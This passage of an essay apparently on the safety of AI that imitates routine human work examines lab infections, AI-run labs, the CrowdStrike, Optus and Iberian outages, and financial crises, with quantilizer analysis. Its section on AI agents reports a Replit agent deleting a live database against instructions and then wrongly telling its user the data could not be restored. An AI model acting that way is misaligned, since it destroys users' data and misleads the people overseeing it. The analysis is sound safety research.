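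The 2025 review covers only about three more years than the 2023 review but includes more than twice as many infections. New accidents in those years are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the 2023 review probably missed many cases. Dhawan and colleagues also say that most causes are unknown or under-reported, which is another reason not to rely on the 69.3% figure.

### Why the counts give no base rate

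The infection risk of a routine action is the number of infections it causes divided by the number of times people perform it. The reviews give an incomplete count of infections and no count of how often people perform each action.

Reporting is patchy, and Blacksell and colleagues warn that their data could be only "the tip of the iceberg". No worldwide rule requires laboratories to report infections, and severe cases are more likely to reach a journal or newspaper. When a disease is spreading in the community, it can be hard to tell whether a laboratory worker caught it at work. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in the 2023 review, which probably reflects how often Americans report infections as well as how often they have them.

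An older study suggests that published reports miss infections. In 1951, Sulkin and Pike surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections, more than four times as many as Blacksell and colleagues found in two decades of reports from around the world. Laboratories have probably become safer since then, but a survey can also find infections that nobody would otherwise have published.

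Nobody counts how many times laboratory workers open a tube, disinfect a bench or pour something down a drain. The following guesses are invented, but they show how much this matters. Suppose published reports capture somewhere between one infection in two and one in 100, and that the world's laboratories performed between 1 billion and 100 billion risky actions from 2000 to 2024. The 712 known infections would then be consistent with any rate between

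(712 × 2) / 100 billion ≈ 1 in 70 million

and

(712 × 100) / 1 billion ≈ 1 in 14,000

If a fleet of machines performed a million such actions a day as safely as people do, it would cause one infection every 70 days at the lower rate and about 71 a day at the higher rate. A developer could not tell from the published record whether human-level safety was good enough.

Even a good average would hide important differences, such as those between a student handling food-poisoning bacteria and a specialist handling Ebola, or between cleaning with fresh disinfectant and cleaning with expired stock. We could also learn little about outbreaks from it. Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, collected 1,126 incidents, of which 81 involved deaths and 148 were outbreaks with at least five cases. Deaths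 depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, while outbreaks depended more on how and where people worked. Leaks through wastewater or the air contributed to both.

The true share of laboratory accidents that become outbreaks must be lower than the one in eight in these figures, because accidents that infect nobody often go unreported, while outbreaks attract investigators. The data do not show how much lower it is.

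### A laboratory run by AI agents

On November 4, 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper in *Nature* about AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents carry out molecular biology experiments. A user describes the goal in ordinary language. According to an earlier version of the work, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one agent plans the experiment with help from others that search the literature and check the stock of chemicals. Another agent writes code to control the instruments, and another runs it and reports the results. The planning agent then decides whether to revise the procedure and try again.

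The most demanding test was to store a short quotation in DNA and read it back. In the 2025 version, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, and people only topped up the chemicals. The version in *Nature* took 11,382 hardware operations, according to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), and recovered the quotation correctly.

People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared chemicals, replenished supplies, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, so they provide little evidence about how safely such a system would handle live pathogens.

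Turner also quotes an outside synthetic biologist, Julius Lucks, who objects that once the operation starts, "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, accepts that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, with steps that a person must authorize and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

### Which errors automation would remove

Automation could prevent many of the infections in these reviews because a robot cannot catch a disease. In the 2023 review, needlesticks, splashes, broken vials and animal bites caused about 10% of infections, and spills caused another 7%. These accidents endanger laboratory staff mainly because staff are nearby when they happen. Many of the procedural errors would also infect nobody if the room were empty.

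Software is also good at dull checks that people skip. AutoDNA's stock-keeping agent already rules out procedures that need chemicals the laboratory doesn't have, and a similar check could rule out anything past its expiry date, which might have prevented the Lanzhou leak. Software can also catch some of its own errors. In one test, AutoDNA's programming agent left out a step, which would have run the instruments on empty containers, and then found and corrected the mistake. According to Turner, the published system runs its code in a simulation before using the real equipment.

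These benefits are plausible, but neither infection review compares automated laboratories with ordinary ones. The benefits also apply more clearly to infections among staff than to escapes. At Pirbright, for example, automating the laboratory work would not have kept wastewater out of the damaged pipes.

Automation also leaves people to deal with failures. The A-Lab at Berkeley, a materials laboratory, runs overnight without staff. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). In a laboratory that handled pathogens, somebody might have to go in and clean up. People would enter less often, but a larger share of their visits would come just after something had gone wrong.

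The A-Lab can detect a jam, but other failures are harder to catch. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of biological experiments. A machine may keep running despite any of these. A technician might notice that a liquid looks cloudy or that a drain smells wrong, but a robot will detect this only if its designers gave it a suitable sensor and set it up to use it.

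Speed can also cancel out a gain in safety. Sisson reports that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher. A biology laboratory that sped up by the same factor would need to be 100 times safer per experiment to avoid having more accidents.

### Can AI models recognize laboratory hazards?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models notice danger in a laboratory. LabSafety Bench (2024) has 3,128 test items, but it does not show the laboratory as a robot would see it or test whether a model refuses unsafe instructions. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does both. It tested 33 models on 164 tasks recorded with a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated cabinet for hazardous work).

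The models first answered multiple-choice questions. Then they had to list the hazards in a scene, explain the risks and write a plan. In dangerous cases, the plan should be to stop, call a person or refuse the task. The table compares trained people with the two highest-scoring models on the open questions.

| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 92.0% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
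| Overall safety score on open questions (out of 100) | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 |
| Share of the experts' listed hazards that they named | 84.8% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Share of the hazards they named that were on the experts' list | 89.6% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Higher-risk situations they underestimated | 5.5% | 32.9% | 22.9% |

False alarms explain part of the large gap in the overall score. GPT-5.2 named 70% of the hazards on the experts' list, not far below the human figure, but more than half of the hazards it named were not on that list. A false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed hazard, although people learn to ignore a system that raises too many. The last row is more worrying because GPT-5.2 underestimated about a third of the higher-risk situations, six times the human rate.

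Sun and colleagues also found that models tended to overlook glassware and other transparent containers. The models performed substantially worse without clear safety instructions.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. GPT-5.2, which scored highest on the test, also helped write its tasks, and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, graded some of the open answers. The scenes focus on hazards a camera can see, such as warning symbols and misplaced equipment, so a model could score perfectly and still miss a cracked pipe under the floor. Guards that check a robot's actions as it works would have the same limit if they relied only on its cameras.

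### The case for attention to accidents

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy research organization GovAI, argues that accidents deserve more attention. Most assessments of AI and biology have focused on people who might deliberately use AI to cause harm. Laboratory accidents already happen regularly, and AI is likely to increase the amount of biological work and the number of people attempting it. Some newcomers will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories with good intentions but little safety training.

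GovAI acknowledges that laboratory accidents usually do less damage than deliberate misuse could. It argues that accidents still deserve attention because they are frequent and because many precautions reduce both risks. For example, keeping track of dangerous materials makes theft harder and makes it less likely that someone will find forgotten vials in a freezer.

The report makes four main proposals. Developers would require proof of safe laboratory practice before giving anyone access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. Insurers, investors and grantmakers would consider a laboratory's safety standards before committing money. Self-driving laboratories would have to meet physical containment standards and have stop conditions, meaning circumstances in which an experiment halts until someone has reviewed it. A central registry would record accidents and near misses, including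 those in work that uses AI.

Stop conditions would suit failures that an instrument can detect in time to act. They would have helped in Lanzhou only if someone had thought to check whether the disinfectant worked or what was in the exhaust. Nobody there appears to have recognized the danger during the leak.

The registry would improve the count of accidents, but it would not show how often people perform each action. Automated laboratories could supply that number, because they can log every operation. AutoDNA's 11,382 operations are a small start, since by the rule of three, a run of that length with no accidents would rule out only accident rates above about 1 in 3,800.

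## How do routine changes bring down infrastructure?

Computer networks and power grids record their operation in far more detail than laboratories do, so investigators can often reconstruct an accident to the minute, and sometimes to the second. According to their reports on three recent accidents, people took a standard or sensible step that was dangerous because of something they didn't know about.

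### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it, called the sensor, runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends its sensors small files that describe suspicious behavior to look for. On July 19, 2024, it sent one "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows machines that received the file began to crash, and the company withdrew it 78 minutes later.

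CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a miscount. In February, the company had released a version of the sensor that could use a new type of search pattern. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for almost five months, because every pattern of the new type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up a 21st value. On July 19, the company released a pattern that required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, which was past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

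CrowdStrike had several barriers against faulty files, but they all missed the same fault. All 12 of its automated test cases for the new type used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program, the validator, checked each new file before release, but it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. More tests of the same kind would also have passed.

Two other barriers were missing. The sensor didn't check whether it was reading past the end of its list; CrowdStrike added that check six days later. The company also didn't release content files in stages, as it did with the sensor program, which went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the program, but not on the content files.

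The file crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). That is an average of about 109,000 for every minute the file was available. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare among the services affected. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but it took until July 29 for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

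CrowdStrike says it trusted the file partly because four earlier releases of this type had worked. None of those releases used the 21st field, so they did not test for the fault. Even four successful independent trials of the same action would have ruled out only failure rates above about 53%, at 95% confidence.

An AI that had learned to release updates by copying CrowdStrike's staff would almost certainly have sent the file too, because the file had passed validation and similar ones had worked. An AI that compared the sensor's code with the definition might have noticed that the code supplied 20 values while the definition specified 21. But the people releasing updates did not normally do that extra review of the code.

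### The Optus firewall upgrade

On September 18, 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, blocked most emergency calls from several states and territories for nearly 14 hours. Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott. The Australian telecommunications society TelSoc republished a detailed summary from the trade newsletter CommsDay, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) quotes and criticizes the review.

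Nokia, which does network operations work for Optus, had upgraded 15 of 18 firewalls without trouble. Before upgrading some kinds of firewall, engineers divert the traffic and then isolate the equipment. The sixteenth firewall was of a kind that normally needs neither step, and engineers had taken neither in six earlier upgrades of that kind. This time an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the equipment "to err on the side of caution", but nobody diverted the traffic.

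Ordinary phone calls failed briefly and then went through by another route. Emergency calls did not recover in the same way, because a phone has to register again for each one. If the usual gateway does not respond, the phone has to select another gateway, another company's network or an older kind of connection. Some phones wasted time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed.

An earlier safety fix probably made this worse. Regulators had been concerned that some Google phones could not reconnect after a failed emergency call, so Optus cut the time a phone spends on each attempt from 600 seconds to 10, to make it retry sooner. During the outage, the shorter time seems to have made phones less likely to switch to another network. Other Australian companies allow between 150 and 600 seconds, and Optus has since gone back to 600.

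Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 84 got through by another path within Optus, 66 got through on other companies' networks, and 455 never connected. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports two deaths related to unconnected calls. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*, written during an earlier Senate inquiry, links the outage to four deaths.

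Several safeguards could have prevented the outage or shortened it. Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not include diverting traffic, although engineers had used a newer one at the same site weeks before. Three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia also classified the work as having no impact, so it skipped a deeper engineering review. Alerts began within minutes, but Nokia's staff took the first for a side effect of the upgrade. Optus asked whether a later alert was related to the work, but nobody investigated. The engineers also missed an increase in failed calls when they ran checks after the change. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states.

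Five customers then told Optus that they could not reach the emergency number. Call center staff were following a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it, more than 13 hours into the outage. Service returned within minutes after Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway. The planners had also spread the work over two nights, which left the gateway locked for about 14 hours instead of about six.

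Schott identified at least ten mistakes and attributed them to "a lack of care about a critical service" and a failure to follow procedure. Information Age's *Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, told senators the outage was "totally personnel failure". The software-failure blog Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the work followed the chosen and approved procedure exactly, and faults Schott's review for not examining why the wrong procedure and risk rating had seemed right to the people who chose them.

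The objection is persuasive about the planning, because when three reviewers miss the same omission, the cause is more likely to be the document or the review process than one careless person. It is less persuasive about the following 13 hours, when several people saw signs of failure and did not investigate. Optus (2026) has since accepted "full accountability". In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator took the company to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of two legal obligations. ACMA (2026) lists a maximum penalty of A$250,000 for each breach.

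Imitation might have prevented this outage. An AI that copied the six earlier upgrades of this kind of firewall would have left the firewall connected, and calls would have continued. But an AI that had learned from firewall upgrades in general might have isolated it, since that is normal for other kinds. Whether isolating the firewall counted as ordinary therefore depends on which jobs the base distribution includes. Staying close to past practice would also discourage an AI from taking extra precautions, including necessary ones.

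### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people. In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found no single cause, but standard steps that operators had taken to steady the grid contributed to the blackout.

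In the half hour before the blackout, power flows on the European grid twice began to swing back and forth. One swing was mainly local to Spain and Portugal and repeated about every 1.6 seconds. The other involved the wider continental grid and repeated about every 4.8 seconds. Such oscillations can damage equipment or split a grid apart if they grow, so the Spanish and French operators had a common protocol for damping them. Gouverneur, in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, lists what they did:

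- They switched on extra power lines, which ties the parts of the grid together more firmly.
- They set a direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power.
- They reduced the flow of power from Spain to France.

The steps stopped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls this a natural consequence of having less power on the lines. Grids carry active power, which runs machines, and reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces more reactive power than it consumes, which raises the voltage. Adding lines and cutting exports both left the lines more lightly loaded.

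The voltage was still within its permitted range after these steps, so they did not cause the blackout by themselves. But they left less room for the next increase, at a time when several means of reducing voltage were weak. One of these was Spain's shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and reconnecting them took time because staff switched them by hand. By 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

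Power plants gave operators less help controlling the voltage than they needed. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required and faced no financial penalty for it. The protective settings that disconnect a plant when its voltage gets too high also often departed from the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. An operator who assumed that all plants met the rules would have overestimated the safety margin.

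Spain allows up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which already left little margin below the voltage at which plants disconnect. When the first plants disconnected, they stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and disconnected more plants. This chain of disconnections was too fast for anyone to interrupt by hand.

| Time on April 28 | Event |
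|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants in Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

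The three losses of generation add up to 2,010 megawatts, about 8% of the demand Spain lost in the blackout. Spain and Portugal both had an automatic defense plan that disconnects customers in an emergency. The plan worked as designed but could not stop this collapse, because it was designed for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers does not lower a voltage that is too high. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation.

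Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), also attributes the blackout to voltage control. It rejects the explanation that the grid had too little inertia, the resistance to sudden changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide. Red Eléctrica has an interest in showing that its staff acted properly, but its account of the steps taken against the oscillations agrees with that of the expert panel, whose leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators.

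An AI trained on the control room's records would have taken the same steps, and without those steps the oscillations might themselves have caused damage. The steps would also have looked safe from the records, because no European blackout had ever started with excessive voltage. A machine could have done better by reconnecting the reactors faster than a person can. An automatic controller that responds to the voltage would be enough for this, without imitation or much intelligence.

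### The outages of November 2026

Several large organizations had technical failures within a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, describe the following cases among others:

| Date | Organization | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began to install over the summer |
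| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights across the United States, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified communications | Patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

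The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked to each other or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that its own did not stem from "AI / agents".

AI may have contributed indirectly to one of them. AI tools have been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organizations hurry to install the fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws. The Associated Press explains that this hurried patching can cause glitches. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. The NSA said its network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP warning had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA.

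Clayton's statement is the only evidence for the connection, and nobody has published a technical investigation to support it. The statement does not apply to the other four outages. Microsoft, for instance, began installing its faulty fix months earlier and has not said what the fix was for.

Still, a warning about a flaw in a common program could raise risk at many organizations at once. Suppose a patch breaks something once in 1,000 installations when engineers have a week to test it, and once in 200 when they have a day. If 10,000 organizations install it, the shorter test raises the number of failures from about 10 to about 50, and the failures arrive closer together. These rates are invented. Waiting is also risky, because attackers can use the flaw in the meantime, so an engineer who patches quickly may be making the right choice and still cause an outage.

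An AI that copied engineers' work in these weeks would also learn to patch in a hurry. Unless the record included the warnings the engineers were responding to, the AI might keep hurrying when there was no emergency.

### AI agents in routine operations

Companies have begun to let AI agents change live systems directly. The public evidence about what goes wrong is much more limited than for the CrowdStrike outage or the Iberian blackout, and it comes mostly from customers, unnamed employees and companies defending their products.

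In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 business executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

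Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. In his response, Masad treated the problem mainly as a missing barrier, since an agent without access to the live data could not have deleted it. Critics saw the episode as proof that such agents are not ready for important work.

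People have made similar mistakes. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted data from the company's main database after mistaking one server for another. But a competent contractor who had just been told to change nothing would be much less likely to delete a database. The agent's deletion therefore looks more like a failure to imitate a skilled person than an accurate imitation of ordinary work. The agent's written explanations don't show which it was, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. A separate development database would have protected Lemkin in either case.

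The role of AI is harder to judge in an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that part of AWS had been down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the tool had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for such a change, but did not in this case.

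Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. An engineer had broader access than intended, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the interruption as very limited, affecting one service that customers use to review their spending, in one region of mainland China. Amazon also said Kiro requests authorization by default before acting.

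Both accounts can be true. Excessive access explains why the deletion was possible, and a person with the same access could have done it. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments to clear faults quickly, and one might do this to a live system by mistake. But neither Amazon nor its critics have shown whether a person would have been as likely as Kiro to do it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to play down Kiro's role, and the newspaper's readers cannot check what the unnamed employees saw.

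Press reports don't give accident rates for agents or for people doing the same work with the same access, and an accident is more likely to make the news if AI was involved. If engineers destroyed live data once in 100,000 changes, then by the rule of three an agent would have to make about 300,000 changes without destroying live data before a company could be 95% confident that the agent was no worse than the engineers. Large cloud companies may already have enough records to make this comparison, if their logs show whether a person or an agent made each change.

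## How do ordinary trades and software changes cause large financial losses?

Trading software buys and sells automatically, so when it fails, it can lose money faster than anyone can work out what is wrong. An ordinary trade can also do great damage without any software error if the market is fragile or many firms have to make the same trade at once.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On August 1 of that year, it lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The trouble began years earlier, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

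The servers ran a router, a program that takes a customer's order and sends it to the exchanges in smaller pieces. An old function on the router, Power Peg, used a running count of the shares traded to stop once it had filled an order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, the company moved the counting to an earlier stage of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop once an order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

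This did no harm for seven years, because nothing switched Power Peg on. Then Knight wrote code for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old code on all eight servers, but one server still had the old code, and there the flag switched Power Peg back on.

The server kept sending pieces of orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of stocks it did not own.

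Staff had a chance to catch the problem before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Later, an unusually large position built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software sending the orders.

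Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a standard response when something breaks just after a software release, and it usually helps.

An AI might well have avoided the first mistake. Copying files to eight servers and comparing them afterward is easy to automate, and the SEC says a simple double-check could have prevented the losses. But an AI that had learned from engineers how to respond to a bad release would probably have repeated the second mistake, and more quickly. To avoid it, the AI would have needed to know what the old code would do if it ran again, and nobody had tested that code since 2005.

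Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders. An AI trained on the company's past repairs would have learned to fix problems just as narrowly. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

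### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and then largely recovered within about 40 minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official explanation from a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index, and selling them protected the company against a fall in the shares it owned.

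The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If volume jumps from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, such a program goes from selling 1,800 a minute to 9,000, even if few people want to keep what they buy.

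The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, standing offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, after which the price of the E-mini began to recover, but some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

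Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. Traders who buy and resell within the day normally absorb a temporary surplus of sell orders, but together they never held more than about 6,000 contracts. The mutual fund company was trying to sell more than 12 times that number.

Whether this order caused the crash is disputed. It was a legitimate hedge and made up only about 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. Nanex, a market data company, argues that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately against standing offers to buy, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. A different paper of theirs, also titled *The Flash Crash*, offers suggestive evidence for a further cause. Traders normally keep futures and share prices in line by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the other.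 When this trading broke down, the seller had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone.

The US government later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a British trader, had contributed to the crash by placing orders he intended to cancel. The trading data seem consistent with the regulators' original explanation, which does not depend on his orders.

Some people blamed high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and that this pattern did not change during the decline. They are therefore unlikely to have triggered the decline, though their usual behavior may still have been harmful in a falling market.

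These explanations are compatible, since a large order is more dangerous when buyers are scarce and the link to other markets has failed. An AI that had learned only how to place such orders on calm days could have placed this one too. But prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarcer before the sale began, so the danger was partly visible. The company's program could not slow down or stop in response because it ignored the price, but a careful human trader might have, and a good imitation of that trader would have done the same.

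### The UK pension-fund crisis

Knight's error and the mutual fund company's order each began at a single firm. In September 2022, the UK government bond market nearly broke down because many pension funds had followed the same standard practice.

A pension fund that has promised fixed pensions owes money decades into the future. When interest rates fall, it needs more money today to cover those promises. Long-term gilts (UK government bonds) gain value when rates fall, so funds can hold them to offset the change, as part of liability-driven investment (LDI). Many funds borrowed to buy extra gilts while keeping money in shares and other investments with higher returns. In a letter to Parliament, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Cunliffe (2022), put the total in LDI strategies at over £1 trillion.

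Borrowing makes the hedge fragile when interest rates rise and gilts lose value. Cunliffe gives the example of an LDI fund that has borrowed half the money for its gilts, whose price then falls by about 30%. With £100 million of gilts, the figures would be:

| | Gilts | Debt | Cushion | Gilts as a multiple of cushion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | £100 million | £50 million | £50 million | 2 |
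| After a 30% fall | £70 million | £50 million | £20 million | 3.5 |
| After selling £30 million of gilts | £40 million | £20 million | £20 million | 2 |

To return to its original level of borrowing, the fund has to sell £30 million of gilts or obtain £15 million from the pension funds that invest in it. Those pension funds may be better off than before, because higher interest rates reduce the value of the pensions they owe by more than they reduce the value of their assets. But they may not be able to raise the cash in time.

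On September 23, the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts, which increases as their price falls, rose 1.6 percentage points within days. LDI managers warned the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a short time, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. Those sales would have pushed prices down further and forced more sales.

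On September 28, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day, and yields on 30-year gilts fell by more than 100 basis points that day. The Bank needed to spend only £3.7 billion in its first six rounds of buying, partly because its promise had calmed the market. Pensions Expert reported that by mid-October, LDI funds had built up enough capital to withstand further jumps in yields.

People disagree about how severe the crisis was. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that several industry experts rejected the idea that pension funds could have collapsed on a large scale. The Pensions Regulator said most funds had sensible plans for raising cash. That may be true, but the Bank was mainly concerned about the gilt market, which could have failed even if most pension funds had survived.

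The Bank had already pointed out the risk from borrowing by LDI funds in 2018, and had tested whether the pension funds that used derivatives most could withstand a rise in yields of up to 100 basis points. Other tests used a similar maximum. These limits seemed cautious because the largest daily rise since 2000 had been 29 basis points. Wilkins (2024) observes that LDI aims to lower risk but can increase it.

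### When typical behavior is the hazard

An AI that managed a pension fund by imitating other managers would have adopted liability-driven investment (LDI), borrowed money and kept a cushion of the usual size. These were sensible choices for a single fund. One fund that has to sell £500 million of gilts adds about 4% to a normal day's trading, but 100 such funds selling at once would have to sell £50 billion, which is more than four days' trading.

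In Taylor's guarantee for an AI that trades stocks, as in the rest of the theory of quantilizers, each action has a fixed average loss. But in the gilt market, the loss from one fund's strategy depended on how many other funds used it. If the price falls in proportion to the amount sold, the sellers' total loss grows with the square of that amount, because each extra sale also lowers the price everyone else receives. If AI-run funds joined the market and increased forced sales by 20%, the loss would then grow by 44%, even if each AI behaved exactly like a human manager.

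A KL penalty would have discouraged the safer choice. If only one manager in 20 kept a cushion large enough for a rise of 160 basis points, an AI that always did so would diverge from the managers as a group by about 3 nats. Rewarding the AI for investment returns would also have encouraged a small cushion, since a larger one leaves less money for shares.

Replacing human managers one for one with accurate copies would not add to the sales. But the copies might all imitate the same typical manager, which would remove the differences between funds. Suppose the points at which 100 funds run out of cushion are spread evenly between yield rises of 100 and 300 basis points. A rise of 160 forces 30 of them to sell, and a rise of 200 forces 50. If all 100 instead have a cushion that lasts until 200, the market looks safer in smaller shocks because no fund has to sell, but a rise of 200 forces all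 of them to sell.

Avoiding liability-driven investment (LDI) would have left pension funds exposed to falling interest rates, so it would not have been a good answer. The AI would have needed to estimate how much other funds would sell in a crisis, and its own fund's records contain little information about that.

### Small steady gains and rare ruin

Some trading strategies, such as selling insurance against a market crash, earn a small profit nearly every month and occasionally lose everything. The seller collects premiums for years and then, when a crash comes, may owe far more than all the premiums combined.

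Suppose such a strategy earns 1% a month, with a 1 in 80 chance each month of losing all the money. If 200 traders use it and their losses are independent, about 94 will still be in business after five years. Each will have made a profit in all 60 months and gained 82% in total. The other 106 will have lost everything, so the group as a whole will have lost about 15% of what it started with.

If another 800 traders hold ordinary investments that gain about 35% over the same five years, the 94 insurance sellers will have the highest profits among the 894 traders still in business. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that learns from these 894 careers and ranks them by profit will always choose to sell crash insurance.

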